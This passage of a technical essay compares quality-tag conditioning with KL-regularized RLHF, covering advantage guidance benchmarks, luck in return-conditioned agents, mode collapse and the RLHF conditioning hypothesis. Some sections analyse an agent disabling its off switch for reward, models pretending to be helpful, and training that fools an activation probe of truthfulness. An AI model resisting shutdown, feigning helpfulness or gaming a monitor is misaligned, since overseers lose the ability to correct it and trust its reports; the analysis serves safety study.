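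The most relevant baseline is advantage-weighted regression, which uses exponential weights and so aims at π* itself. Two others, DDPG and FQL, train the policy to raise the estimated value directly, with a penalty for leaving the data. Averaging the scores for each task gives:

| Method | OGBench (9 tasks) | Robomimic (8 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weighting, simple policy | 21 | not tested |
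| Exponential weighting, diffusion policy | 28 | 46 |
| DDPG | 2 | not tested |
| FQL | 27 | 38 |
| Threshold tag with guidance | 37 | 56 |

The tag had the best or joint best score on 13 of the 17 tasks. It scored lower than some baselines on others, such as a large maze where it scored 75 and two baselines scored 98. On some tasks, scores varied widely between the four training runs.

A hard threshold did better than a method aimed at π*, probably because it was easier to train and tune rather than because it is a better target. Frans and colleagues point out that exponential weights give a few actions most of the influence in each training batch, so the network learns less from the rest. Tuning the tag also took less compute, because each new β for exponential weighting requires another training run.

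An ideal threshold tag should make w irrelevant, as explained earlier. In practice, performance rose with w up to a point and then fell, probably because the policy strayed too far from the data. At high w, a single network that made both the tagged and untagged predictions worked better than two separate networks. This suggests that the benefit of a larger w depends partly on how a network generalises.

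In another experiment, Frans and colleagues replaced the tag with a goal, such as a location in a maze. The probability of reaching a goal varies gradually between actions, so in theory changing w should have an effect here. Raising w from 1 to 3 improved the average success rate on 17 of 24 tasks, lowered it on three and left four unchanged. Success in a giant maze rose from 4% to 30%, but many of the other changes were small.

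In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to real robots that fold laundry and make espresso, using the words "Advantage: positive" as the tag. They preferred adjusting the threshold to using a large weight w, because large weights can push movements to the extremes of the data and make the robot move aggressively.

### Policies that ignore the requested quality

A quality tag can only help if the network's output depends on it. Zhou and Levine tested whether it does in October 2026 on 20 OGBench manipulation tasks, using policies that take a requested advantage as an extra input. These policies often produced actions of the same quality regardless of the advantage requested, and when asked for high advantages, they usually produced actions with lower ones.

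To find the cause, Zhou and Levine replaced the true advantages in the training data with random ones and compared the updates that training would make to the network. The two sets of updates pointed in almost the same direction, so the network was learning very little from the labels. They also measured the average squared distance an action moved when the requested advantage changed from the 10th to the 90th percentile. This was less than half the average squared distance it moved when they changed the random noise from which the policy generates an action.

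Success rates also stayed flat as the requested advantage changed. A transformer with more than twice as many parameters succeeded no more often. Its actions varied more with the request, but its training updates were still insensitive to the labels.

If the tag has no effect on a network's output, prompting with it gives the prior, π₀. The divergence from π* is then KL(π₀, π*), however well developers chose the labels. In the earlier example with normally distributed rewards, this divergence is 0.5 nats at β = 1 and 2 nats at β = 0.5.

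One likely reason is that the data usually contain only one action for each state. The network is therefore rarely trained on both a good and a bad action for the same state, and it can remove most of its training error by imitating the data without using the advantage.

### Two changes to training

Zhou and Levine's first change is to train an ordinary policy without an advantage input, and then a second network that outputs only a correction to that policy. The ordinary policy already accounts for whatever does not depend on the advantage input, so the second network can reduce the error further only by using that input.

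The second change, which they call action imagination, supplies the missing comparisons. For each recorded state, they draw seven more actions from the ordinary policy, estimate their advantages with the value function, and train on all eight. They also rescale each advantage relative to the other actions in the same state, which worked much better than rescaling over the whole dataset.

Each change made the policy more responsive and more successful, and combining them worked best. Changing the request then affected the actions more than changing the noise did. Three imagined actions were too few, and using more than seven helped little.

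When generating actions, their full method, Advantage Guidance, contrasts a request for high advantage with a request for low advantage. To test this step separately, they sampled from the same trained policy with the contrast, with ordinary guidance, and with a plain request. All three did about equally well on OGBench, but the contrast was clearly better on six tasks from OCBench, a newer benchmark whose data come from near-expert demonstrations. Those demonstrations cover a narrow range of actions, and success dropped sharply because plain requests for very high advantages fell outside that range.

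Average success rates over the 26 tasks were:

| Method | OGBench (20 tasks) | OCBench (6 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weighting | 44% | 42% |
| Threshold tag with guidance | 45% | 69% |
| Plain request for a high advantage | 47% | 56% |
| EDP, which raises estimated value directly | 61% | 69% |
| Advantage Guidance | 67% | 83% |

Advantage Guidance had the best or joint best average on 17 of the 26 tasks. Much of its lead on OGBench came from a puzzle on which it succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 64% for EDP and under 3% for the first three methods in the table. But on one task in a scene with several objects, it succeeded 38% of the time, while imitating the above-average actions succeeded 85% of the time. Drawing many actions and keeping the one with the highest estimated value did slightly better than Advantage Guidance on OGBench, but used much more computation.

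These success rates do not show that the policy matched π*. For the single-cube tasks, Zhou and Levine requested advantages one standard deviation above and below the average, with label noise of 0.1 and w = 1. Their formula then gives β = 0.005, so if one action is one standard deviation better than another, its probability relative to the other should increase by a factor of e²⁰⁰. No network could learn such a ratio from the available data.

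Their test of different noise levels supports the same conclusion. Reducing the noise from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the nominal β 100 times smaller, yet performance hardly changed. They chose the best w for each noise level, but the nonzero weights they tried on OGBench ranged only from 0.75 to 4, which can offset a factor of about five. The contrast evidently leads to good actions, but the β in the formula is a poor guide to the distribution they come from.

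### Rewarding luck

An advantage averages over whatever might happen after an action. Decision Transformers and similar methods instead condition on the return a run achieved, which also depends on chance.

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 5, and a gamble gives 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. Both actions have prior probability 0.5. The gamble's average reward is 1, so KL-regularized RL at β = 1 makes the safe action e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the gamble. But conditioning on a reward of 10 always selects the gamble, because the safe action never gives 10.

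Weighting each run by its exponentiated payoff also fails. The safe action gets a weight of e⁵, or about 148, and the gamble gets 0.1 · e¹⁰ + 0.9, or about 2,203, so this weighting favors the gamble by about 15 to 1.

| Rule | Chance of the safe action | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 50% | 3.00 |
| Condition on a payoff of 10 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Condition on a payoff of at least 5 | 91% | 4.64 |
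| Weight by exponentiated payoff, β = 1 | 6% | 1.25 |
| KL-regularized RL, β = 1 | 98% | 4.93 |

RL exponentiates the average payoff, while the weighting rule averages the exponentiated payoffs, which favours actions with a small chance of a large win. In this example, the weighting rule prefers the gamble whenever β is below 5/ln 9, or about 2.3. The exponential tag reproduces π* when the reward is fixed, but the result is therefore far from π* if developers assign the tag by the payoff of each run. Assigning it by the average payoff of each action reproduces π* again.

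*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proved that an agent can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if knowing the outcome would not change the predicted behaviour of the environment. A payoff of 10 fails this test because knowing that a run achieved it reveals that the gamble succeeded.

Paster and colleagues also tested the problem on a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random and the agent wins by making a 128 tile. A Decision Transformer won 57% of games at best, and training it on all five million steps instead of 5% of them made no difference. They then grouped the recorded runs so that a run's group gave no information about its luck, and conditioned on each group's average return. This raised the win rate to 81%, compared with 70% for a strong method that learns action values.

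Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed that even a nearly predictable environment can cause trouble. If one action always pays 0.99 and another pays 1 with a probability of 1%, requesting 1 always selects the second, which earns 0.01 on average. They also proved a limit on how far an agent can fall short of the return it was asked for:

shortfall ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

Here ε is the chance that a step departs from its usual result, α is the share of recorded runs with the requested return, and H is the number of steps, each worth at most one point. With ten steps, ε = 0.1% and α = 10%, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of ten. If nothing is random and the data contain the best possible return, requesting it gives optimal behaviour.

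Luck distorts the result less when the outcome is only a win or a loss. Conditioning on a win multiplies each action's prior probability by its chance of winning, so better actions gain relative to worse ones. By the theorem of Frans and colleagues, the resulting policy is at least as good as the prior. But the effect can be weak, since an action that wins 60% of the time gains only a factor of 1.2 over one that wins 50% of the time.

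An agent's optimism about chance events can occasionally help with safety. The forum post *predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* argues that agents built by conditioning a predictive model will not resist certain kinds of shutdown. Suppose a task gives a reward of 10, but 10% of the time a shutdown leaves the agent with nothing. Disabling the off switch prevents this but lowers the reward by 0.5. RL at β = 1 favours disabling the switch by a factor of 1.65, because doing so raises the average reward from 9 to 9.5. An agent conditioned on a reward of exactly 10 never disables it, because the reward is 10 only when the agent leaves the switch alone and no shutdown happens to occur.

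### When luck reaches language models

None of this affects a model that writes one response and receives a reward that depends only on the prompt and the response, so the earlier formulas for tags still apply.

When tags come from noisy human ratings, luck again affects which answers get the good tag. Suppose two answers have the same average rating, two points below the threshold for a good tag. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 for the first answer and 0.5 for the second, the first gets the tag 2.3% of the time and the second about 0.003%. Conditioning on the tag therefore multiplies the odds of the more controversial first answer over the second by about 700, while RLHF on the average rating leaves those odds unchanged. Developers can avoid this by basing the tag on a reward model's prediction of the average rating.

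Facts that a model cannot determine have a similar effect. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, "I don't know" earns 0.5, and the model's guesses are right 30% of the time. Each guess has a fixed reward, but the reward is effectively random for a model that cannot distinguish its right guesses from its wrong ones. Requesting a reward of 1 makes the model guess every time. RL averages over the questions, and at β = 0.1 it favors "I don't know" by a factor of e², or about 7.

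Tools and longer conversations introduce chance more directly. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which the environment responds to each output with text drawn from its own distribution and the agent gets a single reward at the end. For example, a web search may return a useful page or an error. Paster and colleagues also list conversation among the tasks where outcomes depend partly on chance.

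*RC-GRPO* (2026) uses quality tags in this setting, training a tool-using model with a high-reward token before each turn of a successful run and a low-reward token before each turn of a failed one. Since these runs only succeed or fail, the tag still favours turns with a better chance of success. A tag for runs that are unusually fast or use few resources would be riskier, because a reckless shortcut that occasionally works could account for most of the fastest runs. Developers could reduce this problem by restarting from the same point several times and tagging each turn by its average result.

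Hidden information causes a separate problem for such agents. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that a model trained to imitate people who knew more than it does can treat its own actions as evidence about what they saw. If experts order a certain repair only after inspecting a machine, a model that orders the repair may continue as though an inspection had found the fault, even though none took place. Prompting with a high-quality tag does not fix this, because the tag does not tell the model what an inspection would have found.

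### From continuous actions to text

The calculations about luck apply to text as well as to movement. The finding that policies ignore requests is harder to apply to language models. A text corpus also tends to contain only one continuation of each passage, so a language model could learn to imitate without using the tag. But Korbak and colleagues' tags greatly reduced toxicity, so their model clearly used them. Tags for qualities that are harder to recognise, such as whether a long argument is correct, seem more likely to go unused.

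Developers can test for this in much the same way as Zhou and Levine did, by requesting each grade for the same prompts and scoring the results. They can also easily apply action imagination to text by sampling several answers to each prompt from the reference model and tagging all of them.

Developers could also build a counterpart to the correction network by keeping the untagged model fixed and training a small network to adjust its next-token log-probabilities. Multiplying the adjustment by w would then apply guidance.

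How a tag enters a network can affect a robot's performance. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, compared putting a tag in a robot's text prompt with feeding it directly into every layer of the network that produces movements. With the same labels, feeding it in directly raised successes from 21 to 27 out of 30 attempts at stacking bowls, and from 12 to 17 at hanging a key. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning entry in a clothes-folding contest, also judged that a single tag token is probably too weak. In robots like these, one network reads the prompt and another produces the movements. A language model reads the tag and writes its text with the same network, so the signal has fewer chances to be lost.

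The values of w at which guidance fails in control tasks do not carry over to language models. There, guidance shifts an action through a continuous space and can push it beyond anything in the data. In text, the main danger is that guidance inflates the probability of rare tokens. Developers would have to find a safe range of w for each language model by experiment.

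## Whether RLHF runs reach the posterior themselves

The calculations so far assume that RLHF reaches π*, the optimum of its objective. A real training run may stop early, stay near the prior for reasons other than the KL penalty, or lose kinds of text that π* would keep. A tagged model that reproduced π* perfectly could therefore still differ from a chatbot trained with RLHF.

### What the direction of the divergence changes

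RLHF penalises a model much less than next-token training does for leaving out kinds of text, because the two minimise opposite directions of the KL divergence. If a model never writes a set of texts with total probability s under π*, but keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts, the divergence that RLHF minimises is −ln(1 − s). Leaving out half of π*'s probability therefore lowers the RLHF objective by only 0.07 reward points at β = 0.1 and 0.0007 at β = 0.001. Noise in the reward estimates can easily hide this loss.

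Researchers often call the direction of KL divergence that RLHF minimizes "mode-seeking" and the direction that next-token training minimizes "mass-covering". GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this contrast holds when the model is too simple for its target. For example, a single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks settles on one peak in RLHF's direction and spreads over both in the other. A flexible model recovers both peaks in either direction. Large language models are flexible, so the direction matters mainly when training stops before it converges.

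Pinsker's inequality, which *TMPO* (2026) uses to argue for the mass-covering direction, gives the same bound in RLHF's direction. If either divergence is at most δ, no outcome's probability can be off by more than √(δ/2), or 10 percentage points at δ = 0.02. The two directions differ more for rare texts. At 0.02 nats of RLHF's divergence, a kind of answer with a 1% share of π* could vanish completely, which the same limit on the mass-covering divergence would rule out.

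RLHF also trains only on the model's own samples, so once a kind of answer stops appearing, there are no examples of it left to reward. Changing the reward does not fully solve this. *MaD-RL* (2026) constructs rewards that make reinforcement learning minimise either direction of the KL divergence when the target distribution is known. For the mass-covering direction, the reward can be the target probability of an answer divided by the model's own probability. This reward is high for answers the model produces too rarely, but it can affect training only if the model still produces them occasionally.

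### Weak penalties and early stopping

In practice the KL penalty can be too weak to determine where training ends. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used β = 0.001. The KL divergence from the starting model was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1, and the paper suggests the penalty may have been unnecessary.

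At that β, an advantage of 0.01 reward points multiplies an answer's odds under π* by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, π* would be 500,000 nats from the prior, and a divergence of 100 nats would correspond to β ≈ 0.07. The runs evidently stopped far short of the π* defined by their nominal β.

PPO, the training algorithm, also limits how far each update moves the model from a recent version of itself. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that this makes divergence from the starting model grow much more slowly. They set the explicit KL penalty to zero in all but one set of experiments, which is consistent with Hilton's remark that a well-tuned algorithm can work without one.

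In the remaining set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty and measured true quality with a large reward model that stood in for human judges. True quality depended only on the model's KL divergence from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The penalty did raise the training reward at a given divergence, so penalised and unpenalised models were different distributions even when their true quality was the same. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to settings, and Lambert writes that a larger penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given divergence.

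Under ideal conditions, an RLHF run that takes small steps and stops early reaches π* exactly, with β set by the step size and the number of updates. Suppose each update maximises average reward minus β_step · KL(new model, previous model). The tilts from successive updates then multiply, as in repeated rounds of exponential tagging, so stopping after n updates gives π* with β = β_step/n. For example, 100 updates with β_step = 50 give β = 0.5.

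Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) explicitly use this kind of moving reference in *Regularized Score Centering*. Their penalty keeps the model close to the version that generated the current data, and they periodically replace that version with a newer one. Real updates only approximate the ideal ones because samples are limited and changing one answer's probability in a network also changes the probabilities of other answers.

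Some training runs use no KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025) drops it for models that learn long chains of reasoning, on the grounds that they have to move far from the initial model. Its reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. With a right-or-wrong reward and β = 0, the objective has no unique optimum.

Other runs may use a penalty with a different optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same question, may have penalised KL(π₀, π) by accident. The optimum under that penalty is proportional to π₀(x)/(Λ − r(x)), where the constant Λ exceeds the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. At β = 1, the three answers have probabilities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48 under this optimum, compared with 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 under π*.

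### Measuring the distance from the posterior

A plot of average reward against KL divergence can show how far a run is from π*. As with threshold tags, the distance is the model's KL divergence minus that of the π* with the same average reward.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, estimated the best possible curve and compared real runs with it. They start from ln(π*(x)/π₀(x)) = r(x)/β − ln Z. Averaging this over π*, then over π₀, and subtracting gives

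gain in average reward = β · [ KL(π*, π₀) + KL(π₀, π*) ]

In the three-answer example at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.297 and 0.267 nats, and the gain is 0.564. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also express the gain as a covariance under the prior, which lets them estimate it without training by weighting the original model's answers by exp(r/β).

On a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-n sampling came close to the limit, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it. This gap is direct evidence that the trained models did not match π* for any β. The comparison is most reliable near the prior, because the divergence estimated from n samples per prompt cannot exceed ln n. That cap is 6.9 nats for 1,000 samples, whereas RLHF runs can move tens of nats from the prior.

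Gao and colleagues likewise found that PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling. They explain that a model can change in ways unrelated to reward. If training altered the wording of a 200-token answer by 0.05 nats per token without affecting its quality, it would add 10 nats to the KL.

The path of a run can matter too. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the KL divergence of ordinary RLHF overshot and then fell back as the run converged. Developers who stop at a fixed KL limit could therefore stop during the overshoot. Spreading each answer's reward over its tokens gave a higher reward at almost every divergence, even though the final reward was the same kind of score. Ordinary RLHF's lower reward therefore came at least partly from the optimisation.

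### The square-root relation

Korbak and colleagues could not explain why average reward grew roughly in proportion to √KL(π, π₀) in Anthropic's runs. The Anthropic paper offers a general explanation. For a small change in the model, reward changes in proportion to the size of the change, while KL grows with its square, so the change in reward is proportional to √KL.

Tilting a normal reward distribution gives the same relation without requiring the change to be small. If the prior's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, completing the square gives

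exp( −(r − μ)² / 2σ² ) · exp( r/β ) ∝ exp( −(r − μ − σ²/β)² / 2σ² )

The average reward rises by σ²/β, and KL(π*, π₀) = σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β leaves

gain = σ · √(2 · KL)

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that no policy can exceed this gain if the reward is sub-Gaussian under the prior, meaning that its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. This also follows from the formula for J(π), which is at most β · ln Z for any policy. For such rewards, β · ln Z is at most μ + σ²/(2β), so a policy's gain is at most β · KL + σ²/(2β) for every β. Setting β = σ/√(2 · KL) makes this bound equal to σ · √(2 · KL).

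So the Bayesian account can produce the square-root relation, but observing the relation does not show that a run follows π*. Suppose σ = 1 and a run achieves only half the possible gain at every KL divergence from the prior. Its gain is still proportional to √KL, but it gains 4 points at 32 nats from the prior, while π* gains the same amount at 8. The run's divergence from π* is then 24 nats. Researchers would also have to check the slope, which requires measuring σ on samples from the prior.

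Gao and colleagues also saw the training reward grow roughly linearly in √KL with no KL penalty. The related formula that they fitted to true quality,

quality = d · (a − b · ln d), where d = √KL

also describes methods such as DPO, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Very different training procedures can evidently produce similar curves.

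For normally distributed rewards, both divergences in the exact formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues equal σ²/(2β²), and the formula reduces to the square-root law. Other reward distributions give different curves, so the law is not universal. Monteiro Paes and colleagues go further and say that their formula disproves square-root scaling.

### Collapse in the target and collapse in training

RLHF often makes a model's output less varied. An early version of Anthropic's assistant, for example, kept recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. This loss of variety can occur because π* itself is less varied or because training fails to reach π*.

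GX-Chen and colleagues show that π* itself concentrates on the highest-scoring texts when β is as small as in Anthropic's runs. A smaller β cannot rescue a rare answer that is only as good as a common one, because π* keeps their prior odds at every β. A rare answer with a higher reward overtakes the common one when

β < (difference in reward) / (difference in log prior probability)

For C and B in the three-answer example, this happens when β is below 1/ln 3, or about 0.91. In one of their simulations, the formula predicted a switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy's preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

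*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse because π* gives every answer a nonzero probability if the prior does. π* does have this property, but it offers little protection because the probability can be tiny. At β = 0.2, answer A has a probability of 0.0003 under π*, so users would hardly ever see it.

Training can also collapse toward one answer when π* does not. Suppose 70% of the prior's answers are wrong, and two right answers have probabilities of 20% and 10%. Under π*, the odds between the right answers stay at 2 to 1. Policy gradient, the basic method behind PPO, reinforces an answer when the model samples it, so the more common right answer receives more reinforcement. If each answer has its own adjustable score and training follows the average gradient with no KL penalty, the odds grow to 5 to 1 when 90% of answers are right,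 and 14 to 1 at 99%.

A KL penalty can correct the loss of variety if training continues long enough. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested GRPO on a toy problem with 100 actions and two equally rewarded regions, and it covered both regions whenever the penalty's weight, β, was positive. They therefore attribute the loss of variety in ordinary reinforcement learning to optimisation, and note that developers rarely train models to convergence. When they used GRPO with a KL penalty to train a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to find paths through graphs, the model explored relatively few kinds of route. Adding a reward for diversity helped considerably.

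Both causes probably contributed to the results of an experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, who rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model equally for answering "1" or "2". With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one run collapsed onto a single answer. Most collapsed onto "1", which was already more likely under the starting model and so would be more likely under π* too. But the runs that collapsed onto "2" cannot have matched π*, because π* keeps the starting model's ranking of equally rewarded answers.

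Their remedy changes the target by raising the rewards of good but rare answers until every good answer has the same probability under the new optimum. Many runs then produced "1" and "2" almost equally often. On creative questions, the method also produced more distinct answers than standard reinforcement learning, and a separate reward model scored its answers higher. To imitate this target with a tag, developers would have to tag rare good texts more often than common ones.

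### New samples and a fixed corpus

A tagged model learns from a fixed corpus, while reinforcement learning scores new texts that the model writes as it trains. Suppose developers tag 100,000 texts whose rewards are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of them will score about 4.3. At β = 0.2, π* has an average reward of 5, and about three quarters of its texts score above 4.3. To match π*, the tagged model would have to extrapolate, because almost all of its tagged examples are worse than the texts it should write.

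Reinforcement learning can reach rare, high-reward texts in stages. The prior produces a reward above 5 only once in 3.5 million samples. After training has raised the average reward to 2, with the same spread, such a reward appears about once in 740 samples, and the algorithm can reinforce it. Tagging can also work in stages if developers keep sampling and tagging new text, as Quark does.

New samples also take the model into regions where the reward model is less reliable. The Anthropic paper split its human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised the policy against one of them. The two reward models gave similar scores early in training, but later the held-out one gave lower scores. A tagged model that stays close to its corpus is less likely to run into such errors, but it also misses real improvements beyond the corpus.

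Anthropic addressed this by collecting comparisons of its latest models' answers, retraining the reward model, and training a new policy against it. The final reward model picked the preferred answer 74% of the time on the original data and 67% on the newer models' answers, so good answers had become harder to tell apart. When the total amount of data was the same, people preferred a policy trained on a mix of old and new comparisons. Each new reward model defines a new π*, so a fair comparison with prompting needs tags based on the last reward model.

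### Whether RLHF amounts to conditioning

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) ask whether an RLHF-trained model is still a predictor. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that RLHF selects a conditional of the pretrained distribution instead of, for example, turning the model into an agent with its own goals. They are unsure whether this is true. They suspect that implicit penalties and early stopping work about as well in practice as an explicit KL penalty, although without the explicit penalty RLHF is no longer mathematically equivalent to inference.

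Even if the hypothesis is true, developers may not know which condition the model has learned. Training for helpfulness could select text by a helpful AI, or text by an AI pretending to be helpful. Suppose that under the prior, 90% of helpful answers come from sincere authors and 10% from pretenders, and both write the same answers to the training questions. The reward is the same for both, so exact conditioning leaves the odds at 9 to 1. If the pretenders would answer a new question badly, the model could then give a bad answer 10% of the time. Real training might instead settle on one kind of author, which could be either.

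Tags make the condition more explicit, because developers know which texts received the tag and why. The condition is still ambiguous, though, since sincere and pretended helpfulness can receive the same tag. Hubinger and colleagues suggest using the log probability that an output has a specified property as the reward, which at least gives the condition a clear meaning. They also recommend bounded rewards, which limit how far the model can move from the prior.

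One objection to the hypothesis is that RLHF updates the model too strongly. In the earlier example of inoffensive text, training with β = 0.001 would condition on the approval of a thousand independent readers, which is far more evidence than anyone has collected. Stopping training early weakens the update, but the result may not be the posterior for any natural amount of evidence.

Hubinger and colleagues treat mode collapse as another warning sign, because a model that drops equally good answers has departed from the Bayesian limit and may have done so in less visible ways too. The extra KL that PPO and GRPO use also suggests a departure from that limit. Neither finding rules out a looser version of the hypothesis, in which the model is still a predictor but the condition it predicts under is distorted.

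Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true quality at almost the same KL divergence, and that the larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. This fits the hypothesis, and they suggest that a larger model may simply provide a better prior for the same Bayesian update. Hubinger and colleagues consider this weak evidence, since other accounts of RLHF could well predict the same result.

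Output probabilities alone may not settle the question. Suppose developers reward a model using a probe that estimates from its activations whether it is being truthful. Training could raise the probe's score by changing the activations, without making the answers more truthful. A second model, trained only to predict the first one's text, could have identical output probabilities, but its training would not reward activations that mislead the probe. Both models would have the same divergence from π*, even though the probe might be trustworthy on only one of them.
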